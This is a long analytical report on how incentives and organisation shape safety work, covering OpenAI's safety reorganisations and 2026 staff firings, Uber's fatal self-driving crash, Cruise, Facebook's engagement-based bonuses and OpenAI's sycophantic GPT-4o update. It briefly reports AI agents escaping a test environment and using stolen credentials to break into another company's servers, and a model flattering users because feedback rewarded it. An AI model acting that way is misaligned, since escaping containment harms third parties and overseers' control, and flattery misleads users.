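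A merged division could also improve safety researchers' careers. Managers who understand their work would judge them for promotion, and they could move to other research and back without seeming to change sides. A vice-president whose title covers both areas is answerable for both. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the merger makes most sense where safety work and capability work help each other.

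Putting safety testing and product launches under the same management makes less sense when the two compete. If a test suggests that a model is unsafe a week before launch, the tester's manager, or that manager's manager, may also be responsible for getting the model out. Even if nobody gives an improper order, the tester knows who will decide next year's headcount and may start to read an ambiguous result as a pass.

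A merger also hides conflicts over resources. When one vice-president divides a single budget between safety and everything else, a shortage of chips for safety work looks like ordinary planning. A separate safety team would have to request the chips and be refused, and the press could eventually report the refusal.

The Superalignment team was separate, with its own leaders and a public promise of compute, but it still ran out of compute because people outside the team controlled the chips. Neither a separate safety team nor an integrated one is enough unless somebody who isn't responsible for the launch can protect the budget and stop a release.

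The most sensible compromise is probably to put safety research inside the research division and leave the decision to release a model outside it. The researchers would then get information early, and the people who approve a launch wouldn't depend on the research division for pay or promotion. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could make the release decision now that Altman has left it, provided it can require changes as well as recommend them. The evidence from OpenAI can't settle the argument, because the company has changed its structure so often, and its models even faster, that nobody could say which arrangement made which model safer.

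### Three firings

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

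OpenAI fired three safety staff around the end of September. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's own investigation of the break-in, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

Each gave a different account of the reason:

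- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said that the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department had not done so.
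- Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". He had been working with other companies on keeping AI models open to monitoring, and the three wrote in a joint letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

They also denied having leaked concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site.

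OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and it told Forlini there was a pattern of misconduct. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), OpenAI also said that the breach of trust went beyond what the three had disclosed and that it does not fire anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI did not publish the details.

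Outsiders can't tell who is right. An employer may have good reasons to keep an investigation confidential, including the privacy of the people it dismissed. Three people who have just lost their jobs may not tell the whole story. But the effect on the remaining staff depends on what they believe, and without details they have to guess.

If they believe Korbak, they will conclude that being frank with an outside investigator can get them fired. If they believe OpenAI, they will conclude that it punishes people for mishandling information. Even that may affect safety work more than other work, because someone who helps an auditor investigate a break-in, or compares monitoring methods with another company, has to decide almost every day what to share, while an engineer who speeds up ChatGPT seldom does. The stricter and vaguer the rule, the more reason people have to avoid such jobs. Clear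 written rules on what staff may tell an auditor would help in either case, as would written reasons for any dismissal.

People are more cautious when they have more to lose. Suppose a researcher would lose shares worth $4 million if OpenAI dismissed her, and she thinks working closely with an auditor raises her chance of dismissal by five percentage points. Her expected loss from doing so is $200,000, more than most bonuses for good safety work would cover.

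Kahn reported that when Superalignment ended in 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never used it. OpenAI later told the senators that it would not cancel such shares, whatever people had signed. The provision could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never used it, and some of Kahn's sources gave it as their reason for staying anonymous.

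In 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had worked on safety for a time, over alleged leaks. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* attributes this to The Information. Aschenbrenner later said that human resources had given him an official warning for sending the board a memo about weak protection against espionage, and that OpenAI had questioned him about his views on safety and security before firing him. This is his side of the story, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*.

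In about two and a half years, then, OpenAI dismissed five people who had worked on safety, all over the handling of information. There is no public count of the product engineers it fired for the same reason, so these cases don't show that it treats safety staff more harshly than others. Employees don't have that count either, and the cases they hear about probably shape their expectations more.

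The three who lost their jobs in 2026 feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end METR's work or greatly reduce outside auditors' access. OpenAI did not end METR's work, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI dated 16 November 2026, lists METR as one of four outside organisations that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company.

The fear about access has more support. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge of 12 September. As with the compute, OpenAI delivered less than it promised, but it can defend what it delivered by reading the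 promise more narrowly. OpenAI says the pilot fulfils its commitments under the White House Accord, a later voluntary agreement.

### A resignation without a dispute over facts

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned at the start of October 2026 and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his view that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", an approach he thought no longer adequate as AI becomes more capable. He pointed to the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during tests. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake cannot lead to a disaster.

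Robinson wrote that his colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", but that the company was not taking enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next". If he is right, hiring people who care more would not help much, because they would face the same pressure to launch, like the worker in the earlier example who cares about safety but spends every hour on releases.

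OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These sensible measures could reduce the harm from a mistake, but they do not show whether OpenAI rewards an employee who asks for another month, which was closer to Robinson's complaint.

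### The pause and the withheld model

OpenAI also made two decisions in 2026 that suggest safety sometimes counts there. In the summer, it paused some of its training. On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

OpenAI withdrew the model the day before its annual developer conference, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) noted, which was a bad time for a company seeking good publicity. Constantin reports that the model had failed OpenAI's own safety tests, so the test results stopped a launch. Few of the responsible-AI staff in the interview studies could report a similar outcome.

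This is good evidence that OpenAI's safety tests had real influence in September 2026, but weaker evidence about the company's usual incentives, because OpenAI was under unusual pressure that summer. Its agents had broken into another company, METR had published its findings, and Amodei had called on the industry to slow down, a plan Altman backed. Managers who hold back a model under those conditions might not do so in a quiet year with a competitor about to launch.

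The pause also shares a weakness with the compute pledge, because OpenAI can end it when it likes. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman at the end of October to keep the pause in place until independent oversight exists, and to protect whistleblowers.

Three days after OpenAI confirmed that it was withholding the model, the Wall Street Journal reported the three firings. Employees who saw both stories that week could learn that a failed test can stop a launch, which gives testers a reason to do careful work. They may also have learned from the firings to be careful about whom they share information with.

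### Did the shortages cause any harm?

The missing compute could have contributed only indirectly to the Hugging Face break-in, which did real damage to another company. The Superalignment team studied how to control future systems much smarter than people, and it ended two years before the incident. The immediate failures were that agents got out of a test environment and that stolen credentials worked. Better isolation and security would have dealt with both, and neither needs much compute.

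The later reorganisations don't explain the break-in either. OpenAI announced the merger of safety and research in the same month it disclosed the incident, which left little time for the new structure to affect anything. The reported end of the Preparedness team came weeks after the break-in. Staff departures in 2024 and 2025 are a more plausible contributor, since experienced people might have spotted the weakness, but that is speculation. The April 2025 ChatGPT update, which OpenAI withdrew within days, is easier to trace to a decision inside the company, but that decision was to launch the update and had nothing to do with a shortage of chips.

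The most likely harm is that some research was never done. With 17 units of compute instead of 2, the Superalignment team might have found a method that now helps OpenAI monitor its agents, or it might have used the compute on ideas that failed. Leike wrote that it was getting "harder and harder to get this crucial research done", and he was in a good position to know. But he could describe only the experiments his team could not run, and nobody knows what they would have found.

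## Uber's self-driving unit: testing on public roads without a safety division

Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), had more than 1,000 employees in early 2018 and no safety division. ATG was developing software to drive modified Volvo SUVs and tested them on public roads with a human operator at the wheel, who was supposed to take over in an emergency. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, one of these cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk.

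The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), covers the seconds before the collision and how Uber ran the unit.

### What the software did

The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away. The car was travelling at 44 mph.

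| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
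| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its type, such as following a lane. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the earlier positions. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. ATG knew that people do this, because it trained its operators to watch for them.

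The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding the collision would have required braking harder than ATG's limit of about 0.7 g. In that situation, the car was designed to hold off braking for one second, a delay called "action suppression", while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. The operator got no alert when this second began. ATG told investigators that it was worried about false alarms making a car brake violently for no reason. If a crash was still unavoidable after that second, the car was designed to sound an alarm and begin to slow gently, not brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

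ATG's limit on braking mattered as well as the delay. The company let deceleration increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second, so if the car had begun to brake 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have slowed by only about 8 mph.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which ATG's self-driving system switched off whenever it was controlling the car. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. With its braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had a reputation to protect, but a British research centre's track test also found that the standard car either stopped in time or slowed considerably. ATG had technical reasons for switching the system off. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise between commands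 from the two systems. ATG and Volvo solved both problems within nine months of the crash.

### What the operator was doing

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and back up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could have prevented the crash.

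The operator's phone use broke ATG's rules, and she was responsible for it. But the NTSB cites decades of research showing that people are very bad at watching an automated system for rare failures, and that they get worse as the system improves. She had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. A company that relies on people for this kind of monitoring has to check that they are doing it.

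### What the unit lacked

Each car had a camera pointing at the operator, but ATG's supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, before the crash, these reviews caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Under ATG's disciplinary policy, using a phone while operating a car meant dismissal, but ATG dismissed only nine of them and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the recordings of the operator in the crash.

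The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, was also the safety manager, so the same person was responsible for keeping the cars running and for deciding whether they were safe to operate. ATG had no formal safety plan and enforced its drug-testing policy so loosely that the operator was not tested even after the crash.

Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people. The driver watched the road, and the other person recorded anything unusual on a laptop. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) then removed the second person and gave the driver a tablet that made recording simpler. The remaining operator had more to do, and nobody else was in the car to notice if the operator used a phone. Other developers, including General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two operators, according to Fortune (2019).

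At least one manager objected. Days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager, emailed the unit's leaders about poorly trained or vetted operators and accidents "nearly every other day", and asked them to put a second person back in each car. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) and Sherman's *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (2018) both rely on The Information, which obtained the email. Miller's accident rate is much higher than the one in ATG's records, which list 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over about 18 months, or roughly one a fortnight. In 33 of those, another vehicle hit the test car. Miller may have been counting minor damage and manual driving too, but his request for a second operator was sound whatever the rate.

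The operator had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. ATG based it on professionalism, collaboration, and "initiative/ownership". None of these criteria directly measured whether she watched the road, which was her main job. A camera was already recording whether she did, so this was easy to measure, unlike the important task in the usual multitask problem.

### Miles, demonstrations and bonuses

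The best evidence that ATG wanted more driving is Uber's statement to the NTSB that moving to one operator per car had let it run more test cars. The change doubled the miles a pair of operators could log, according to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*.

In March 2018, the New York Times reported on pressures at ATG, citing company documents and two people familiar with the Arizona operation. According to Autofile's summary, ATG was struggling to reach a target of about 13 miles for each time a human had to take control. Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, averaged about 5,600 miles in California. ATG was also under pressure to offer a driverless service by the end of the year, and its Arizona managers wanted to give Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, a "glitch-free ride" in April. Khosrowshahi had earlier considered closing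 the unit, according to a passage of the same report quoted by Boing Boing (2018).

The claim that managers cared about mileage for its own sake is also fairly well sourced. Business Insider's *Uber employees describe a stressful and 'ridiculous' culture* cites half a dozen employees and internal documents as evidence that Eric Meyhofer, who ran ATG, wanted to impress Khosrowshahi with figures such as miles driven. The evidence that operators felt they should skip bathroom breaks to log more miles is weaker, because it comes from one former operator, Ryan Kelley, whom Uber had fired. Uber said he had let a car roll through a stop sign and not reported it, which Kelley denied.

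It is less certain whether the planned demonstration affected the braking. Brad Ideas' *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, a commentator's account of an earlier Business Insider investigation, says that managers ordered a smoother ride before Khosrowshahi's visit and that engineers reduced hard braking as a result. The NTSB's report gives only concern about false alarms as the reason. Both explanations could be true, since unnecessary braking is unpleasant for passengers and dangerous in traffic. Business Insider's statement that engineers had "completely disabled" hard braking is exaggerated, because the software could still brake at up to 0.7 g when that was enough to avoid a collision.

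There is much less support for the claim that staff earned bonuses for miles. Business Insider's article on the unit's culture describes pressure but no bonus formula, and the NTSB's account of ATG's rewards mentions no payment for mileage. Employees' shares may have been a stronger incentive. Business Insider reported that senior engineers could earn $300,000 to $400,000 a year, and that many expected another couple of hundred thousand dollars if Uber's IPO went well. It quoted one person as saying that some colleagues kept quiet about the car's performance for this reason.

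ATG's metrics also favoured smooth rides. According to CityLab (2018), it counted a "bad experience" whenever a car braked too hard, jerked or did anything else that might startle passengers. This measure penalised hard braking for a shadow, but it didn't register a failure to brake for a person unless the car hit them. Miles per intervention has a similar flaw, because a cautious operator who takes over early makes the figure worse. The NTSB notes a related criticism of California's rule that developers report how often their systems disengage, namely that a company can improve its number by letting the software keep driving in riskier situations.

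### How the board ranked the causes

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also cited ATG's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures to address their inattention as contributing factors, and called all three "a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

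Visual Expert was surprised that the board ranked the operator first after describing so many failings by the company. The criticism is fair if one reads the ranking as a measure of responsibility, but the NTSB states that it does not assign fault or blame. The ranking is also a poor guide to prevention. ATG had already caught 18 distracted operators, and dismissing this one would have removed only one such person, whereas regular checks would have covered everyone.

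An investigation like this can establish who held which job, which rules existed, how often anyone enforced them and what the company rewarded, but it is much weaker on motives. The NTSB could show that ATG removed the second operator and that this allowed more cars on the road. It could not show that a manager would have kept two operators if Khosrowshahi had not been coming. No one can say whether a second operator would have looked up in time.

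Hindsight is another difficulty. Investigators who know the outcome can usually find mistakes that led to it, and nobody investigates a company with the same gaps but no death. Several dozen developers were testing automated vehicles at the time, but the NTSB did not compare their safety departments. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice-chairman, wrote that the crash was "predictable and avoidable", but Miller's email is better evidence of that because he wrote it before the crash.

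ATG had driven perhaps 3 million miles in autonomous mode. American roads had about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles in 2018, so a fleet as safe as the average driver would have had roughly a 3% chance of a death over that distance. The chance that at least one of the many developers would have a fatal crash was higher, and people study Uber because it was the one that did, so bad luck remains possible. But 3% is low enough to suggest that something was wrong, and the missing checks are a plausible explanation.

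### What Uber changed

Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash and commissioned an outside review. When it resumed in December 2018, it drove only a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. ATG removed the one-second delay, quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could build up and changed the software to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In ATG's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

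Uber also created a separate safety department and hired a head with long experience in the field. It moved operator training and operational safety there from the operations department, so the people assessing risk no longer reported to those running the cars. Any employee could now ask for a halt to testing. ATG also began building a safety management system, which it expected to finish by 2024. This is a formal set of procedures, borrowed from aviation, for finding risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work.

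The NTSB thought these organisational changes might bring the most long-term benefit, but it formally concluded only that the planned system and the new oversight of operators begin "to address the deficiencies". Its one recommendation to ATG was to finish the system. The listed changes do not include a new basis for bonuses or promotions.

Staff disagreed about how much had changed. In an internal survey from October 2018, obtained by Business Insider, 82% of ATG employees said they could report safety concerns without retaliation and about 4% disagreed. Several of the 10 current and former employees it interviewed described a "hit list" of people who had complained. Both could be accurate, since 4% of 1,100 people is 44, and most employees never have to report anything serious. Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'* describes a staff meeting in November 2018 at which Meyhofer, who still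 ran the unit, defended its culture by saying that his teenage children had wanted to visit the office over Thanksgiving. But Khosrowshahi admitted that "we have screwed up".

Uber sold ATG to a competitor, Aurora, in 2020 (Fortune, 2025), about four years before the system was due to be finished, so nobody can know whether it would have worked at Uber.

### Cruise in 2023

Cruise kept two operators in its test cars when Uber used one, but it later ran robotaxis with no operator inside. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

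More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day, but its representatives did not mention it in those meetings. They played a video, hoping that regulators would see the dragging for themselves, but a poor internet connection interfered. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and General Motors hired to review the episode, blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Cruise's leaders had been preoccupied with correcting press reports that blamed their car for the first collision. The firm did not find that they had set out to deceive anyone. A company paid for this review, whereas a public agency investigated Uber, but the review still criticised Cruise.

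Uber was missing safety roles before its accident, whereas the worst leadership failure at Cruise came after its collision, when employees had the facts and their leaders were concentrating on the company's image. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, and Cruise's chief executive resigned in November. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. It cited the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market, so the collision was probably only part of the reason.

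## Facebook and ChatGPT: usage figures in staff reviews and launch decisions

Uber's self-driving unit wanted more miles because it hoped they would lead to a working product. For a social network or a chatbot, usage is much closer to the final goal because it brings in advertising or subscriptions, and it is very easy to count. Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) and OpenAI both relied heavily on usage figures, and people at both companies who raised safety concerns lost arguments because of these figures.

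Usage figures can affect safety work through employees' pay or through launch decisions. Employees have a reason to spend their time raising a usage figure if it counts in their performance reviews. A company that considers usage when deciding whether to release a change can also end up keeping safety work from users, even if the people who did that work are well paid.

### How Facebook tested a change

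*How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021), an MIT Technology Review investigation, describes how Facebook chose its machine-learning models. The company tracked "engagement", meaning any use of the platform, from posting to just looking. One of its many measures was L6/7, the share of people who had logged in on six of the previous seven days. Before launching a new model, a team tried it on a small group of users and measured the effect on likes, comments and shares. If engagement fell too much, the team discarded the model.

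Facebook applied the same test to models for catching posts that broke its rules. This is a problem because harmful posts tend to be popular. In a public note in late 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a simplified chart in which engagement rose as posts came closer to breaking the rules. So a model that hides such posts will tend to lower engagement, and a better model will lower it more.

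In December 2017, Facebook decided to rank posts by a new metric, "meaningful social interactions", which gave points for interactions such as likes and comments. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, links the decision to a fall in commenting, liking and resharing. Monika Bickert, a Facebook executive, defended the metric in an interview carried by Texas Public Radio (2021), saying it prioritised conversations between family and friends, which research had found to be good for well-being.

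Usage figures are some evidence of what people want. In an internal document published by Gizmodo, a Facebook employee called the evidence for ranked feeds "extensive, and nearly universal", because people use Facebook less as soon as the company turns ranking off. But the same employee thought ranking made the overall experience worse. People can use a product more while getting less out of it, and counting likes does not reveal when this happens.

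### Projects that staff learned to drop

A former AI researcher who joined Facebook in 2018 told Hao that his team had found, in "study after study", that models built to maximise engagement increased polarisation. The team also found that users who engaged with melancholy posts could easily slide into more and more negative material. It proposed that Facebook stop maximising engagement alone for these users. Proposals like this made senior managers hesitate. (Facebook said it could find no documentation of this one.)

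According to Hao, Facebook tied reviews and salaries to completing projects successfully, so employees soon dropped the projects that met resistance and worked on those their leaders wanted. One favoured project tried to predict whether someone broadcasting live video was about to attempt suicide, so that staff could alert the emergency services. It needed no change to the ranking of posts and hardly affected engagement. The researcher considered such prediction nearly impossible and called the project "more of a PR stunt". Facebook disagreed and said the project had led to more welfare checks, but it did not publish how many of those were real emergencies.

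In this account, the engagement test used in launch decisions affects a researcher's pay even if engagement isn't on her review form. She needs completed projects for a good review, and managers approve projects that don't threaten engagement, so she picks those.

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had spread machine learning through Facebook, founded its responsible-AI team in April 2018 with five people. The team discussed ideas such as hiding extreme comments by default, and hoped to gain the power to stop AI projects that broke its guidelines. Former employees said it was hard to get money for work that did not help growth, and the team received few resources.

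In September 2018, three weeks after President Trump accused technology companies of bias against conservatives, Zuckerberg met Quiñonero and made bias in AI models his top priority. The responsible-AI team got more staff and money, and built a tool for checking whether a model works equally well for different groups of people. As of March 2021, product teams did not have to use the tool, and no one had asked the responsible-AI team to work on the ranking systems that spread misinformation.

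Hao argues that Facebook favoured work on bias because it could help ward off regulation and so protect growth. Facebook denied this and said it had built the team "because it was the right thing to do". It also said work on misinformation was spread across the teams with the relevant expertise.

The account of how staff chose projects is plausible, partly because it resembles what responsible-AI staff at other companies told Rakova and colleagues. But much of it comes from former employees, some anonymous, and Hao's broader claim that everything Facebook does follows from Zuckerberg's desire for growth is too strong. On a January 2019 call with investors, Zuckerberg said the company had cut viewing of viral videos by more than 50 million hours a day to improve well-being (Facebook, 2019). A company that cared only about engagement would not have done that, although a chief executive could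 make an exception that an ordinary employee could not.

### The 2019 bonus change

In February 2019, Zuckerberg told staff that their bonuses would partly depend on progress on "the major social issues facing the internet and our company". *Facebook's Employee Bonuses Now Hinge on 'Social' Progress* (Lev-Ram, 2019) reported that the change covered nearly 36,000 employees. The old formula had six factors, including growth in users, increased sharing and better products. The Irish Times also lists revenue and savings from efficiency. Four goals replaced the old factors: making progress on the social issues, building new experiences that improve people's lives, supporting the businesses that use Facebook, and communicating better about the company.

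None of the four goals had a fixed weight. Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, told Lev-Ram that there was no easy formula for measuring progress and that "this is going to be our first time figuring this out". The board's compensation committee made the decision. Facebook's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2020), a shareholder document covering executive pay, confirms that the goals had no target levels and that the committee had full discretion. The committee's members are independent directors, but Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes and controlled the board, as Fortune (2021) noted.

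The formula for an executive's bonus was

bonus = salary earned in the period × target percentage × individual rating × company rating

Only the company rating depended directly on the four goals. In *How Facebook is changing employee bonuses to focus on social progress*, Newton imagined an ordinary employee with a $150,000 salary and a 15% bonus target. Facebook paid bonuses every half-year, so the target for each half was $11,250. In both halves of 2019, the committee set the company rating at 110%, which added $1,125. The employee would have lost that amount if the committee had withheld the extra ten points because Facebook had failed on social issues.

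The individual rating mattered more. Executives could get ratings of 0%, 85%, 100%, 125%, 200% or 300%. If the same scale applied to Newton's employee, a rise from 100% to 125% would have been worth about $3,100, and a rise to 200% about $12,400. The employee could influence that rating through their own work but, as one person in 36,000, could hardly affect the company's progress on misinformation. So an employee whose manager still judged them on growth had little reason to change.

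Many Facebook managers apparently rewarded staff for growth. *Facebook Is Still Prioritizing Scale Over Safety* describes how product teams set goals every six months, using data scientists' estimates of how much a product could grow. The goal was typically growth, but sometimes a reduction in harmful behaviour. Facebook called hitting it "impact", which could count for a large part of a product manager's review. Hao wrote in March 2021, two years after the bonus change, that pay incentives were "still tied to engagement and growth metrics". Frances Haugen, a former product manager who leaked thousands of pages of internal documents that year, gave a similar account. Bonuses depended on how many meaningful social interactions a product generated, according to a summary of her account by EFF, a digital-rights group.

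These accounts are consistent with Facebook's published formula, because a company can remove growth from its company-wide rating and keep it in individual ones. When Newton asked former employees about the change, one said it seemed "like a big deal" and another called it "not that meaningful". A third former employee, whom Newton quotes from another reporter, expected it to change everything if it stopped teams from making decisions by their metrics, but feared politics and infighting if nothing measurable replaced those metrics.

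The social goal has formally remained in place. The table shows how the committee scored the company in the years covered by three of its shareholder documents: the 2020 one, Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2022) and a filing by Meta (2026). Each also includes a general statement that the committee considered results across all four goals.

| Period | Company rating | What the committee specifically took into account |
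|---|---|---|
| First half of 2019 | 110% | Business, engineering and product achievements |
| Second half of 2019 | 110% | The same |
| First half of 2021 | 110% | The privacy programme, new products, business performance, reputation |
| Second half of 2021 | 100% | Regulatory obligations, efforts to invest in privacy and safety, new products, business performance, reputation |
| 2025 | 115% | Revenue, growth and engagement, wearable devices, AI hiring |

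By 2025 the goal had become "make progress on societal issues related to our business", and none of the specific reasons Meta gave for the 115% rating concerned that goal. The rating did fall to 100% in the second half of 2021, when newspapers published Haugen's documents, but Meta did not explain why, and the pandemic was also affecting its business.

Even a strict committee would have had limited influence over executives. Zuckerberg takes no bonus. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, earned a bonus of about $2.3 million in 2025 and received shares worth $20 million. A company rating of 100% instead of 115% would have reduced her bonus by about $297,000.

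The effect of the 2019 change cannot be cleanly isolated, but the leaked documents suggest that it did not transform decisions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that the documents show Facebook tracking harms meticulously while ignoring employees' warnings about design decisions. In the interview with Bickert, the presenter described a memo from April 2020, more than a year after the change, in which Zuckerberg appeared unwilling to adopt an extra safety measure if it reduced interactions too much. Bickert answered that those interactions were the kind that research links to well-being. She also pointed out that Facebook had given up revenue by pausing some advertising for safety reasons.

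### Lawsuits and a proposal to pay for child safety

In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading users about the safety of its platforms. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing platforms that harm young people, and awarded $6 million. Proxy Impact's *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026), a campaign document by an investor group, used the verdicts to argue for tying executive pay to child safety, and asked shareholders to request a study of whether Meta could do so.

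Proxy Impact draws on press investigations and internal documents, some released in the lawsuits. By its account, Meta halted a study in 2019 after finding that people who gave up Facebook and Instagram for a week were less anxious and depressed. Zuckerberg later rejected a formal proposal to ban beauty filters that internal research had linked to poor self-image among teenagers. This is stronger evidence about launches than about pay, because it concerns what Meta's leaders knew and which products they allowed, not the goals that individual employees had to meet.

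Meta's board replied that the existing pay programme already "adequately incentivizes our executives to act on our company priorities", that its committee was best placed to design executive pay, and that the study was unnecessary. Proxy Impact correctly answered that the programme contains no measurable condition on child safety. Its claim that the verdicts prove the programme inadequate is less convincing, because lawsuits take years and a verdict in 2026 largely reflects older decisions.

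A good child-safety metric would also be hard to find. Meta's reports of child sexual abuse material rose from 15.8 million in 2019 to 30.7 million in 2023, which could reflect more abuse or better detection. After Meta began extending end-to-end encryption, which prevents it from reading messages, reports fell by 6.9 million. A bonus for fewer reports would have rewarded executives for making abuse harder to detect.

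### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it excessively flattering. When a user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. The technical term is sycophancy, which also covers endorsing a user's doubts, anger or impulsive plans.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of the decision. In the last stage of training, OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and helpful, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and other features. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but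 OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The automated tests before launch generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their behaviour with that of other users. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Its safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress.

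Some expert testers, who try each model by hand, said the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of those impressions alone. It launched the update because users in the trial had liked it, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

The trial was a poor check on sycophancy because it measured whether users liked the answers, which training had already rewarded. If people enjoy flattery, both the training and the trial would favour it. The hand testers were the only independent check, and OpenAI overruled them. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

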